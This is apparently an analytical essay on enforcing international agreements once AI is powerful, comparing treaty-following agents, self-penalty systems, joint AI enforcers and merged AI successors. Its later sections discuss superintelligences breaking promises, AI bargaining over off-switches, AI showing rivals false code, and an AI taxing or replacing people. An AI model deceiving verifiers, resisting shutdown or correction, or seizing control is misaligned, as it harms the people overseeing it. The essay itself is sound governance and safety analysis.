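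To deter a breach, the expected penalty must exceed the gain. Secretly skipping one payment gains the strong state 10, so if the system catches 80% of such breaches, the penalty must be more than 10 / 0.8 = 12.5. Openly abandoning the agreement gains it an extra 10 every year, which is worth 100 today if it values future years as in the earlier examples. The penalty for abandoning the agreement would therefore have to exceed a full year's harvest.

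Proportionate penalties reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose the system wrongly detects a breach in 2% of years. If it could only impose the full penalty of 100, false alarms would cost the strong state an average of 2 a year, a fifth of the payment the system is meant to protect. If it could treat the suspected breach as one missed payment and impose a penalty of 12.5, the average would fall to 0.25 a year.

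The weak state would have to check that the system worked as described. Forethought points out that this replaces one verification problem with another. Even if the strong state built a system that could detect any breach, the weak state would still need to know that the system would act on one. The two states could stage a small breach to see whether the system responded, but the result would be little evidence of whether it would destroy a year's output when required.

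The strong state could try to disable the system before breaking its promise, since the hardware would be on its territory and its engineers would maintain it. The system would therefore have to treat tampering as a breach and respond before the state could finish disabling it. But the strong state has good reasons to want an override, because a hostile country might hack the sensors and trigger the penalty, or the weak state might forge evidence of a breach. An override would also let the strong state cancel the penalty for a real breach, but without one, a successful hack could do it enormous damage.

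Even a system that works perfectly can only deter the strong state from breaking its promise. If the strong state decides that breaking its promise is worth the penalty, the system destroys some of that state's assets and the weak state still gets nothing. The system could instead transfer the assets to the weak state, which would make it more like escrow.

### An enforcer that neither side controls

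An outside force could make a state or company keep its promise, as well as punish it for breaking it. Forethought imagines China and the United States building an impartial military strong enough to deter either of them from breaking a deal. AI systems bound to enforce the agreed terms would control this military.

If a world police force run by people were strong enough to control great powers, governments would compete hard to control it. They could bribe or threaten its commanders, who would have home countries, families and ambitions. Whenever a commander retired, governments would fight over the replacement, and a weak state would usually lose.

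A jointly designed AI might resist capture better. The parties would agree on its motives at the start, and every unit could run the same inspected software. Bribes would be useless if its only goal were to enforce the agreement, and the parties would have no regular appointments to fight over. Forethought says that the motives of such a system could "in principle" be tamper-proof and easy to verify, though the claim about easy verification looks optimistic given the limits of testing.

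A government that wanted to capture the enforcer might also influence its training data, tamper with a software update, or cut off its power and spare parts. The strong state would probably have the best engineers and host much of the equipment, so it would be well placed to do all of these.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes safeguards for a similar problem, in which several countries develop artificial general intelligence together and the United States is the dominant member. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including which aims to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. The trained model would be encrypted and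 divided among the founders, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches.

Most of this could carry over to a joint enforcer, but the kill switches could not, at least in that form. They would stop the United States from seizing an AI development project's system and using it alone, but in an enforcement body they would let a state disable the enforcer before breaking the agreement. The space agreement would need to require both states' consent to shut down the enforcer, and perhaps have the mines stop automatically if it went offline. The danger is that neither state could then shut down a malfunctioning enforcer unless the other agreed.

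The enforcer would also have to keep up with the strong state. If the enforcer started twice as strong but never grew, while the state doubled its strength every year, the enforcer would be only half as strong as the state after two years. The treaty would have to give the enforcer a share of the new resources, or limit it to controlling something easier, such as the route by which all cargo reaches Earth.

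The joint enforcer could fail if the strong state took control of it or became too powerful for it to restrain. It could also fail if its designers got its motives wrong, and both states would then face a hostile army. An enforcer that was very hard to tamper with would also be hard to correct, so a bad agreement might last longer.

Forethought also suggests that the parties could merge some of their functions so that each depends on the other. The early members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy and competition regulation, and some later adopted a common currency, partly to make conflict less thinkable. Two states could go much further by merging their AI systems.

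### A single AI with both sides' aims

The idea of merging AI systems first came up in discussions of how superintelligences might avoid war. LessWrong's *values handshakes* quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, they agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the universe or, if they trusted each other, replace themselves with a single successor that pursued paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor could use each resource for whichever product that resource suited best, and would present a united front to any third party.

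A division leaves two AI systems that would each like more than their share, so each has to watch the other. A merger replaces both with a single system. In the space agreement, that system would run the mines and deliver the weak state's tenth because doing so would be one of its aims. The weak state wouldn't have to police the strong state's agents, because the strong state would have no separate agents doing the mining.

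Building the successor together may also be easier than verifying an existing AI, because an existing AI could show a rival one set of source code and secretly run another. If both parties build a new system, each can watch how it is made. But they would still need to confirm that the strong state had not kept a powerful AI of its own, which it could later use against the successor. Governments also can't rewrite themselves as Alexander's AIs do, so their leaders would still have their old ambitions after the merger.

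In the comments on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), OscarD proposes a joint superintelligence for China and the United States with a "moral parliament", in which each country's values would have some influence over the AI's decisions. He thinks compromises would be easier to make inside one AI than between two, and adds that a joint AI would also solve the enforcement problem.

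The obvious way to give a party a 10% share of an AI's aims is to have the AI maximise a weighted sum of how well each party does by its own standards, with that party's weight set at 10%. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that this can go wrong. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0.

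If Alice and Bob have equal weights, the robot splits the cake. If Alice has a weight of 90% and Bob 10%, giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting the cake scores 20, so Bob gets nothing. Similarly, a weak state with a 10% weight in a joint AI might end up with 0% of the resources, so it should ask for a guaranteed tenth of what the AI gathers instead of a 10% weight. Critch notes that an AI serving only one party can still be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would help one side without hurting the other. His theorem doesn't ensure that each party does better than it would without a deal, which he lists as an open problem.

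Fixed weights can fail when the parties have different beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects this to be worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing. Critch proves that no fixed weights can produce this policy. When beliefs differ, a Pareto optimal AI has to give more priority over time to whichever side better predicts what the AI observes.

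This could hurt a weak state with worse information. Suppose the strong state's weight starts at 90% and the weak state's at 10%. Each year, the strong state assigns a 60% probability to what the AI later observes, and the weak state assigns it 50%. The ratio of the strong state's weight to the weak state's then grows by a factor of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 a year. After ten years, the weak state's weight would be about 1.8%.

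The weak state would have accepted these terms because it expected its own forecasts to be more accurate. If it realised that the strong state was better informed, it could adopt the strong state's forecasts, and the weights would then stay the same. It could also insist on a minimum share, although by both sides' original beliefs this would give up some of the deal's gains. Critch adds that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or to exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement.

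**What if the AI doesn't have the intended aims?** A merged successor with the wrong aims might control all the resources, with nothing of comparable power left to stop it. The other three designs also need reliable AI, but they leave the two states with separate systems. If a treaty-following agent misunderstands the space agreement, people and other AI systems may still be able to correct it.

Nobody yet knows how to build such a successor reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that no one can adjust an AI's internal numbers by hand to give it a particular goal, and argues that current training methods don't produce agents that people could trust not to disempower humanity if the agents were able to. Giving an AI an exact mix of two states' aims would be harder still. Replying to OscarD, MichaelDickens argues that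 if the two countries are willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe.

### How would each design handle the space agreement?

Suppose the strong state first tries to pay 8 instead of 10 by undercounting what it gathers, and a new government later openly refuses to pay anything.

| Design | It pays 8 instead of 10 | It refuses to pay | What the weak state must be sure of |
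|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following agents | The agents refuse to file false accounts | The agents stop mining until the state pays or replaces them | The state has no other agents that could do the work |
| Automated self-penalty | The system disables assets worth more than 2.5 | The system disables assets worth more than 100, but the weak state is still unpaid | The state can't disarm or override the system |
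| Joint enforcer | The enforcer collects the missing 2 | The enforcer takes the full 10 each year | The enforcer is still stronger than the state and free of its control |
| Merged successor | The AI does its own counting and has no reason to cheat | The AI keeps delivering the 10 | The AI has the right aims, and the state has no rival system |

The joint enforcer and the merged successor look best for the weak state if they work, because it would still get paid even if a new government turned against the deal. But they need the most trust at the start. Treaty-following agents are easier to introduce gradually. The two states could first use them for something small, such as sharing satellite data, and see how they handle disputes before any mining begins.

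The designs can also be combined. For example, the strong state could have treaty-following agents maintain its self-penalty system and refuse any order to disarm it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination could enforce a major agreement to share resources, but worries that leaders may find the most promising mechanisms too strange or untested. A weak state would have particular reason to hesitate, because in the space agreement it gives up its alliance years before it learns whether the mechanisms work.

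## Can a promise still bind a party that has become dominant?

In the space agreement, the weak state has to act first and hope that the strong state does its part later. A country whose rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage has a similar problem. It can attack while it still has a chance, or wait and rely on the rival to keep its promises once nobody can stop it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest study this problem with the United States as the country pulling ahead. They ask how it could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use its advantage to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. This promise is modest because, even if it were fully credible, a country could keep its independence and still get no share of the dominant country's gains.

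### Why ordinary reassurance is weak

Penalties that seem heavy today may seem small to a country that AI has made far richer. A fine equal to a tenth of national output today would equal only a hundredth if the economy grew tenfold. A country's present conduct is also poor evidence of how it would act once dominant, because other powers still constrain it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

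"Type shift" is the danger that a dominant party's leaders or their aims will change. No government has ever had as much power as such a party would have, so no leader's record shows how they would use it, and rivals may assume the worst.

A public promise might not bind a dominant United States. A leader who breaks one may lose support at home and trust abroad, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments can punish a breach only if the United States still needs something from them. Patell and Guest expect some deterrent to remain, since leaders may prefer being admired to ruling as tyrants, but they doubt it would be enough.

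Private assurances are weaker still, because a party gives up nothing by making them. The United States and China have only begun to exchange them. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said in November 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

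### Why spending money in advance reveals nothing

A government might try to prove its good intentions by spending heavily on helping others, for example through foreign aid. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show why this would not work. The numbers here are invented.

State A will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless state B attacks first. If B attacks, each side loses 20. If A later tramples B, B loses 80. An aggressive A would gain 100 from trampling B, while a restrained A would gain nothing. If A leaves B alone, both get 0. B cannot tell whether A is aggressive or restrained.

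| What happens | Restrained A gets | Aggressive A gets |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks now | −20 | −20 |
| A spends 15 in advance, and B waits | −15 | 85, by trampling B |
| A accepts a penalty of 60 for trampling, and B waits | 0 | 40, by trampling B and paying |
| A accepts a penalty of 110 for trampling, and B waits | 0 | 0, because trampling no longer pays |

A restrained A would spend at most 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive A would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 100. An aggressive state would pay any sum that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing from seeing A spend it. B also learns nothing from costs that A must keep paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

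In other disputes, a state that mobilises its army can show that it cares enough to bear the expense, and a state that cares less may not do the same. Here, however, the state that B most needs to identify also gains the most from being trusted, so it has the strongest incentive to spend.

A restrained state never incurs a penalty that applies only to a breach, and if the penalty is at least 100, an aggressive state will also keep the promise. B still doesn't know which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to. If the penalty is only 60, an aggressive A will agree to it, wait, and then trample B anyway.

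The penalty also has to deter governments that don't exist yet. A government that valued dominance at 150 would still be better off after a penalty of 110. B therefore has to estimate the probability that some future government will break the promise despite the penalty. Attacking now means a certain loss of 20 for B, and waiting means an expected loss of 80 times that probability, so B will wait only if the probability is 25% or less.

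### Stronger devices and their flaws

Some contingent penalties need no new technology. For example, Congress could make it harder for a president to launch a surprise attack, which would make launching one more politically damaging. But the law would have to cover AI weapons explicitly. Patell and Guest point to the proposed War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, which covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons are close.

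Patell and Guest doubt that any one measure of this kind would be enough, though several together might be. They also consider more speculative devices, which the United States would be very unlikely to accept today.

The United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke a promise not to abuse its power over others. But if the third party had to return the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until after that date to break the promise. AI chips may avoid this problem, because the United States could keep them in another country indefinitely and still use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them after a breach.

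The stake must also grow with American power. Suppose 30 of every 100 American chips are abroad. If the total doubles every year and the number abroad stays the same, the share abroad falls below 4% after three years. The United States would have to keep sending new chips, and a later government could stop. Stopping would at least warn rivals, perhaps while they could still respond.

A dominant country might also take its assets back by force. It would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the first attack. Having to attack both at once makes a breach harder, but perhaps not by much for a country with a decisive advantage.

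**Weapons that can only defend.** Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest take this idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who called such weapons "active shields". The electronic locks that stop individual officers from launching nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they do not constrain the government that holds the codes.

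A weapon of this kind has to detect whether an attack is under way. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. During negotiations, each side would also have an incentive to propose tests it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler rule, such as requiring a missile to disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, would be harder to cheat because the missile only needs to track its own location.

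The other problem is that the United States could threaten other countries by means outside the system. Defensive weapons would not reassure other countries if the United States also had a large ordinary arsenal or could quickly build one. It could also dominate a country without missiles, for example through cyberattacks or political manipulation.

A dominant party could set up a system that automatically destroys or disables some of its own assets if it breaks a promise. For example, a system could cut the power supply to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a slower version of this. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so nobody had to agree to punish Iran.

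An override would pose the same dilemma here as it does for the automated penalties in the space agreement. Automatic destruction also conflicts with the principle that Bessent described, because it would take a military decision away from humans. The United States could also build new AI systems and weapons that the trigger doesn't cover. The trigger could treat building them as a breach, but it would then have to detect secret development as well as open attacks.

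**Constraints that AI systems pass on.** An owner can replace AI systems that refuse to help trample anyone, just as it can replace treaty-following agents. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. If AI systems do most of the work of building the next generation, each generation could refuse to build a successor that lacks the constraint.

Even if the constraint had a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Developers cannot yet make even one generation refuse reliably. A constraint that did survive would also be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's goals to correct a mistake, and this design would make the AI resist some of those changes. Someone could also use the same method to preserve a malicious goal.

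### What if the dominant party is an AI?

An inherited constraint is a promise that a less capable AI makes on behalf of a more capable one. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the more capable AI would not keep any such promise. In its example, people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a promise of a large share of the universe's resources. The young AI has a strong reason to agree because people could still shut it down.

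The essay gives two reasons why the superintelligence would not pay. First, it probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake. Humans evolved a sense of honour because they lived among people they would deal with again, and according to the essay, there is no reason to expect AI training to produce the same thing. Second, it would have no practical reason to pay, because people could no longer punish it.

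The young AI might be sincere and still fail to bind its successor. The essay compares this to adults, who don't usually feel bound by promises they made at age four. People would also be unable to tell a sincere AI from a deceptive or mistaken one. A used-car buyer faces a similar problem. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. A clever dealer who realizes the buyer can't tell the difference will offer the broken cars.

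A promise could bind parties that understood each other's reasoning. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots cooperate even if their code is completely different. If one of them were written to defect instead, the other could not prove that it would cooperate, and so would defect too. Two superintelligences might manage something similar, but humans cannot read an AI well enough to predict what it will become.

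The argument about honour relies on an analogy between evolution and AI training, and it doesn't apply directly to a government whose AI obeys it. Governments consist of people, and some people keep promises that no longer benefit them. But the argument about practical reasons also applies to governments. In the essay's own historical example, European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. The essay also acknowledges that some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and that some of those tribes still exist.

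In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein considers an earlier stage, when AI systems have goals that conflict with ours but only about as much power as humanity. Both sides would then have reason to bargain, but Goldstein thinks deals would often fail because the AI side could quickly grow stronger through more data and computing power, sudden new abilities, or AI-led research.

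Some of the deals would change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI systems at once, while being allowed to improve themselves, even within limits, would make them stronger and able to demand more next time. Fearon pointed out the same difficulty with strategically valuable territory, where each concession helps the other side win the next dispute.

Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, trading with AI systems so that both sides gain more from peace, and giving AI systems a role in democratic institutions. A cap could make a sudden shift in power gradual, and the two sides might handle a gradual shift through a series of small bargains. But the right of AI systems to improve themselves is among the things the two sides would be fighting over, so humans are more likely to secure a cap while they are clearly stronger.

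### How much reassurance is enough to prevent war?

The devices look inadequate if B is certain that A will become dominant and aggressive. Patell and Guest think real rivals would be much less certain. They might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would be the one to gain it, or that the United States would use the advantage against them.

In the example, B waits if its overall chance of being trampled is no more than 25%. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that A would get it if so. That makes A 42% likely to become dominant, so B will wait if it thinks a dominant A would be at most about 60% likely to trample it. A set of imperfect measures could plausibly lower that estimate from 80% to 60%, even if it could never lower it to 25%.

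Such doubts are reasonable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that a nuclear deterrent could survive superintelligence, partly because the weaker side has so many countermeasures. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its plans at random, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities if missile defences became too good. The attacker would also need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic way to test the whole plan.

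*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a podcast interview, makes a similar point. If a first strike destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would remain. The interview adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. That is some evidence of restraint, although the country had few bombs then.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less reassuring. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce. The leading country might then build the means for a disarming strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. This suggests that a large enough gap could make a rival's deterrent less secure, though it doesn't answer Fearon's point about testing.

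An advantage might also be temporary. If B expects to catch up within five years, a promise only has to last that long. An escrow could return the assets to A several years after its AI passes an agreed threshold. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so that no one moment gives either side complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He doesn't think promises alone would be enough, but sees them as a baseline for further measures, alongside defences that preserve each side's ability to retaliate.

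Uncertainty can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about who is ahead and go to war, each expecting to win.

Preventing war is also a lower standard than protecting the weaker side. B may reasonably accept a 25% chance of being trampled because war would be worse, and still end up trampled. The weaker B is today, the more risk it has to accept. If B would lose 60 instead of 20 in a war now, it would wait even with a 75% chance of being trampled later. A could therefore prevent war with a weak state while offering it very little reassurance. States without nuclear weapons are likely to be in this position.

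### Which devices must be in place before the shift?

Before A becomes dominant, B has to choose whether to attack or wait, so a device can influence that choice only if B can already see that it will work. Defensive weapons, automatic penalties and inherited constraints all need to be in place before B chooses. B would also need time to inspect them, and the hardware for some of these checks may take years to develop. If A waits until its advantage is obviously close, there may be no time left to build them.

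Escrow can start small, but A has to keep adding to it as A grows stronger. Once A is dominant, escrow works only while A still needs the assets and cannot take them back. Laws and diplomacy are most useful before A becomes dominant, when B can learn from regular contact whether A's aims are changing. After that, their effectiveness depends almost entirely on whether A's own institutions can restrain its leaders.

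Protections that B holds itself are more likely to last. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike doesn't depend on A's goodwill, and neither do AI systems or defences that A has already handed over, provided they contain no hidden controls. A joint enforcer could also survive A's rise to dominance if both sides gave it power in small steps beforehand. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes roughly this scenario, in which two superintelligences carry out a deal through a third AI that they build together.

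After the shift, a dominant government that wanted to keep its word could still install new constraints to stop later leaders from breaking the promise. B would benefit from these constraints but could not force the government to install them.

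## Why would the stronger party agree to be bound?

A commitment device can protect a weaker party only if the stronger one agrees to install it, and a party that expects to dominate has a reason to refuse. It may still accept limits while rivals can hurt it, because it fears a preventive attack. It may also want insurance in case a rival wins, or want something from other people that it can't take by force. Any of these reasons can disappear as its power grows.

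### Insurance against losing the race

Forethought works through an example in which two great powers race for a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power values resources logarithmically, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With logarithms to base 10, losing has a value of 0 and winning a value of 4.

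A power that wins with probability p therefore expects a value of 4p from racing. A guaranteed holding of r units is just as good when log₁₀ r = 4p, or r = 10^(4p). At even odds, r is 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times the amount that is as good as racing.

The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.70, so a power prefers an even split to racing if 4p is at most 3.70, which means that its chance of winning, p, is at most about 92.5%. The same limit applies to its rival, whose chance is 1 − p, so both accept an even split only if each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the favourite will still accept a deal, but only one that gives it more than half.

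| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept. As the favourite's chance of winning approaches 100%, it has less to insure against, so its minimum approaches the whole 10,000 and the surplus vanishes. To give up a tenth of the resources purely as insurance, the favourite would have to believe it had at least a 1.1% chance of losing. A small state that was never in the race can't offer this insurance, because the strong state isn't afraid of losing to it.

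Waiting also shrinks the surplus on average. Suppose the favourite's chance is 80% today, and next year's news is equally likely to raise it to 100% or lower it to 60%. The surplus is 8,409 now, but next year it would be either zero or about 9,700, an average of 4,850. Forethought proves that the expected surplus falls whatever the starting odds. News doesn't shift the odds towards either side on average, because both sides would already have allowed for any shift they expected. But a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it.

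The favourite may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always divided the surplus equally, it would get about 5,790 units by agreeing today, but it would value the prospect of next year's deal as much as a certain 7,150. The weaker side would value that prospect only as much as a certain 70. It could therefore offer the favourite 7,500 today and keep 2,500, and both would do better than by waiting. So the favourite has a reason to sign early, but it can demand more than an equal share of the surplus in return.

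This argument depends heavily on how the parties feel about risk. A government that mainly wants safety and comfort for its people may well value resources roughly as the example assumes, because the first few units matter most. A government that wants to spread its ideology across as many galaxies as possible might value every unit equally. At even odds, the gamble would be worth just over 5,000 to it, so it would gain nothing by accepting an even split. A cautious rival could still get it to agree, but only by offering it more than half.

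Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each side believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each demands at least 6,310 units, and together they demand at least 12,620, which is more than there is to divide. If each puts its own chance at 90%, their demands add up to 7,962 and a deal is still possible. The two governments can therefore reach a deal without accurate forecasts, but both have to take the possibility of defeat seriously.

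### Money that a king could not seize

A strong party may also accept limits to get things that people would otherwise hide, withhold or never produce. The standard example is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced King James II with William and Mary. North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that limits on the Crown made its promises believable and so allowed it to borrow far more.

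The earlier Stuart kings had often raised loans under threat. In 1617 James I took a one-year loan of almost £100,000 from London at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and then paid no interest for several years. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented the kind of people who lent to the government. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from under 3% of national income to around 40%. The government paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s and 3% by the 1730s. When it invited lenders to form the Bank of England in 1694, they subscribed two-thirds of the loan in three days and the rest within two weeks.

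North and Weingast give two reasons why the bargain held. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, so William could believe it would dethrone him too. Parliament also agreed to supply enough tax revenue, which reduced his need to confiscate and paid for his war against France. Concern for his reputation would not have been enough. When a war threatens a ruler's survival, he may care more about having money now than about being able to borrow later. Leaders in a race for dominance could reason the same way.

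Economic historians dispute how much the reforms achieved. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of war and instability. Britain's borrowing costs were also no lower than those of European countries with weaker property rights. They concluded that financial markets don't reward such reforms in the short run.

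Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues that the Revolution was a sharp break. He warns that interest rates can mislead, because nobody can observe the rate on a loan that lenders refuse to make. A lender who distrusts a king also does better to lend less than to charge more, because a higher rate gives the king a stronger reason to default. Cox therefore treats the amount of lending as better evidence, and England's long-term government debt rose from zero before 1693 to £29.6 million in 1715. He also finds a prompt response in Sussman and Yafeh's own figures for long-term loans, on which the interest rate fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699.

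The constitution may not have been enough by itself to reassure creditors. Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that giving several bodies a veto makes a government more credible only under some patterns of political interests. A parliament controlled by people who dislike paying taxes to service the debt might welcome a default. *Questioning Credible Commitment* also argues that creditors needed several kinds of reassurance.

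The Crown also accepted these limits partly because of financial pressure. Cox points out that Parliament at first granted William the customs revenues for only six months at a time. He estimates that Parliament could cut off about 69% of the Crown's annual income under William and Mary, compared with 7% under James II. William accepted Parliament's control over new debt only in 1693, when he desperately needed money for the war.

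William accepted limits while other people controlled something he urgently needed, so the English case supports a narrower claim than that rulers bind themselves because it makes them rich. North and Weingast also describe what can happen when that need ends. Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale and could lend to him instead. AI systems that could finance and staff a government would similarly give it an alternative to relying on its own citizens.

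### When a ruler profits from limits

*Modeling Inefficient Institutions* (Acemoglu 2006) describes a ruling elite that taxes other producers and can choose whether to cap its own taxes by law. In a simple case of the model, the producers make 100 units a year if they expect no tax, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax they expect. A tax of 50% leaves output at 50 units and brings in 25, the most the elite can raise.

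If the elite sets the tax before producers invest, and cannot change it that year, it will choose 50% anyway. A cap could only reduce its income, so it has no reason to adopt one. If the elite instead sets the tax after producers have invested, it would take everything, like the ruler in Acemoglu's earlier model. Producers would expect this and produce nothing. A binding cap of 50% would therefore raise the elite's income from 0 to 25. The elite would still reject a cap of 20%, which would raise only 16, because it accepts the cap that brings in the most revenue, even if producers would prefer a lower one.

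Even when producers fear confiscation, a formal cap may be unnecessary. Suppose they make new investments every year and will stop for good if the elite ever takes more than half of their output. The elite can take 25 a year indefinitely, or seize all 50 once and get nothing afterwards. It will keep an informal promise to take only half as long as it values income next year at least half as much as income today.

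That threat works only if people can keep withholding something. In another version of the model, producers invest in better technology once, at the start, and use it forever. Once they have paid for it, they can't threaten not to invest. The elite would like to promise lower taxes beforehand, because better technology would give it more to tax, but nobody would believe the promise without a binding limit. Acemoglu acknowledges that the model doesn't explain how such a limit could hold while the elite keeps its political power. AI enforcement could be one way to make it hold, and the elite would have a reason to want it.

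The elite no longer wants to be bound if it benefits from the producers' poverty. It may compete with them for workers, in which case ruining the producers keeps wages low, or it may fear that they will use their profits to challenge its rule. When low wages are its only aim, the elite chooses the highest possible tax even if it could bind itself to a lower one. A state that sees a weaker neighbour mainly as a future rival might view that neighbour's growth much as the elite views the producers' profits.

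Income from natural resources also makes political power more valuable, which in Acemoglu's model gives the elite more reason to defend its position by force. The strong state's asteroid mines in the space agreement could have the same effect. If machines the state already owns gather most of its wealth, it needs little investment from others and has more to lose by sharing control.

### Would a superintelligence spare people for their output?

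A superintelligence might show restraint without any commitment device. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models one that wants what people produce, gives no weight to their welfare, and is too strong for them to punish or escape. It can take everything now, which will leave people little reason to produce more, or it can tax them moderately every year.

Suppose that taking everything brings the AI 100 units this year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing people brings 40 every year. Taxing gives up 60 this year to gain 30 in each later year. According to Thompson, the AI will tax if δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40, where δ is the value today of one unit next year, so δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

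An AI might have only one opportunity to deal with people. People could then produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal, and offer to make more if the AI paid in advance. The AI would agree if the goods were worth enough to it, despite the delay, to make the deal better than ignoring people. Thompson adds that an AI might even bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share if people would then produce enough to make the limit worthwhile.

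This reasoning doesn't require the AI to treat people well. Thompson accepts that it also applies to a slave-owner who provides food, healthcare and education because they increase output. A binding promise would still matter to people in that position, because without one their treatment would depend on their owner's yearly calculations.

The reasoning also depends on human work being worth something. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might be better than people at producing zinc, but leave it to them because its own processing power is worth more in engineering. This is a good argument if processing power is scarce, but it is weaker if the AI can cheaply build more machines, because it could then produce zinc without taking processing power away from engineering.

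People also use land and energy that the AI could use for something else. Suppose that machines on the same land would bring the AI 60 a year instead of the 40 it collects in tax, but clearing the land and building them would cost 200. Replacing people would gain the AI 20 a year from next year onwards. If it values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today, those gains are worth 180 today, which is less than the cost, so it leaves people alone. If it values a unit next year at 0.95, they are worth 380, so it replaces them. Patience, which protected people in Thompson's example, here gives the AI a reason to replace them.

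A strike by humans wouldn't help, because the AI would lose little from it. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and suggests that it would have little reason to steal from them. It might still harm them through side effects such as pollution, and Thompson thinks they could perhaps pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could pay with, since an AI that wanted nothing they had would refuse the payment, and one that wanted their land or energy could take them.

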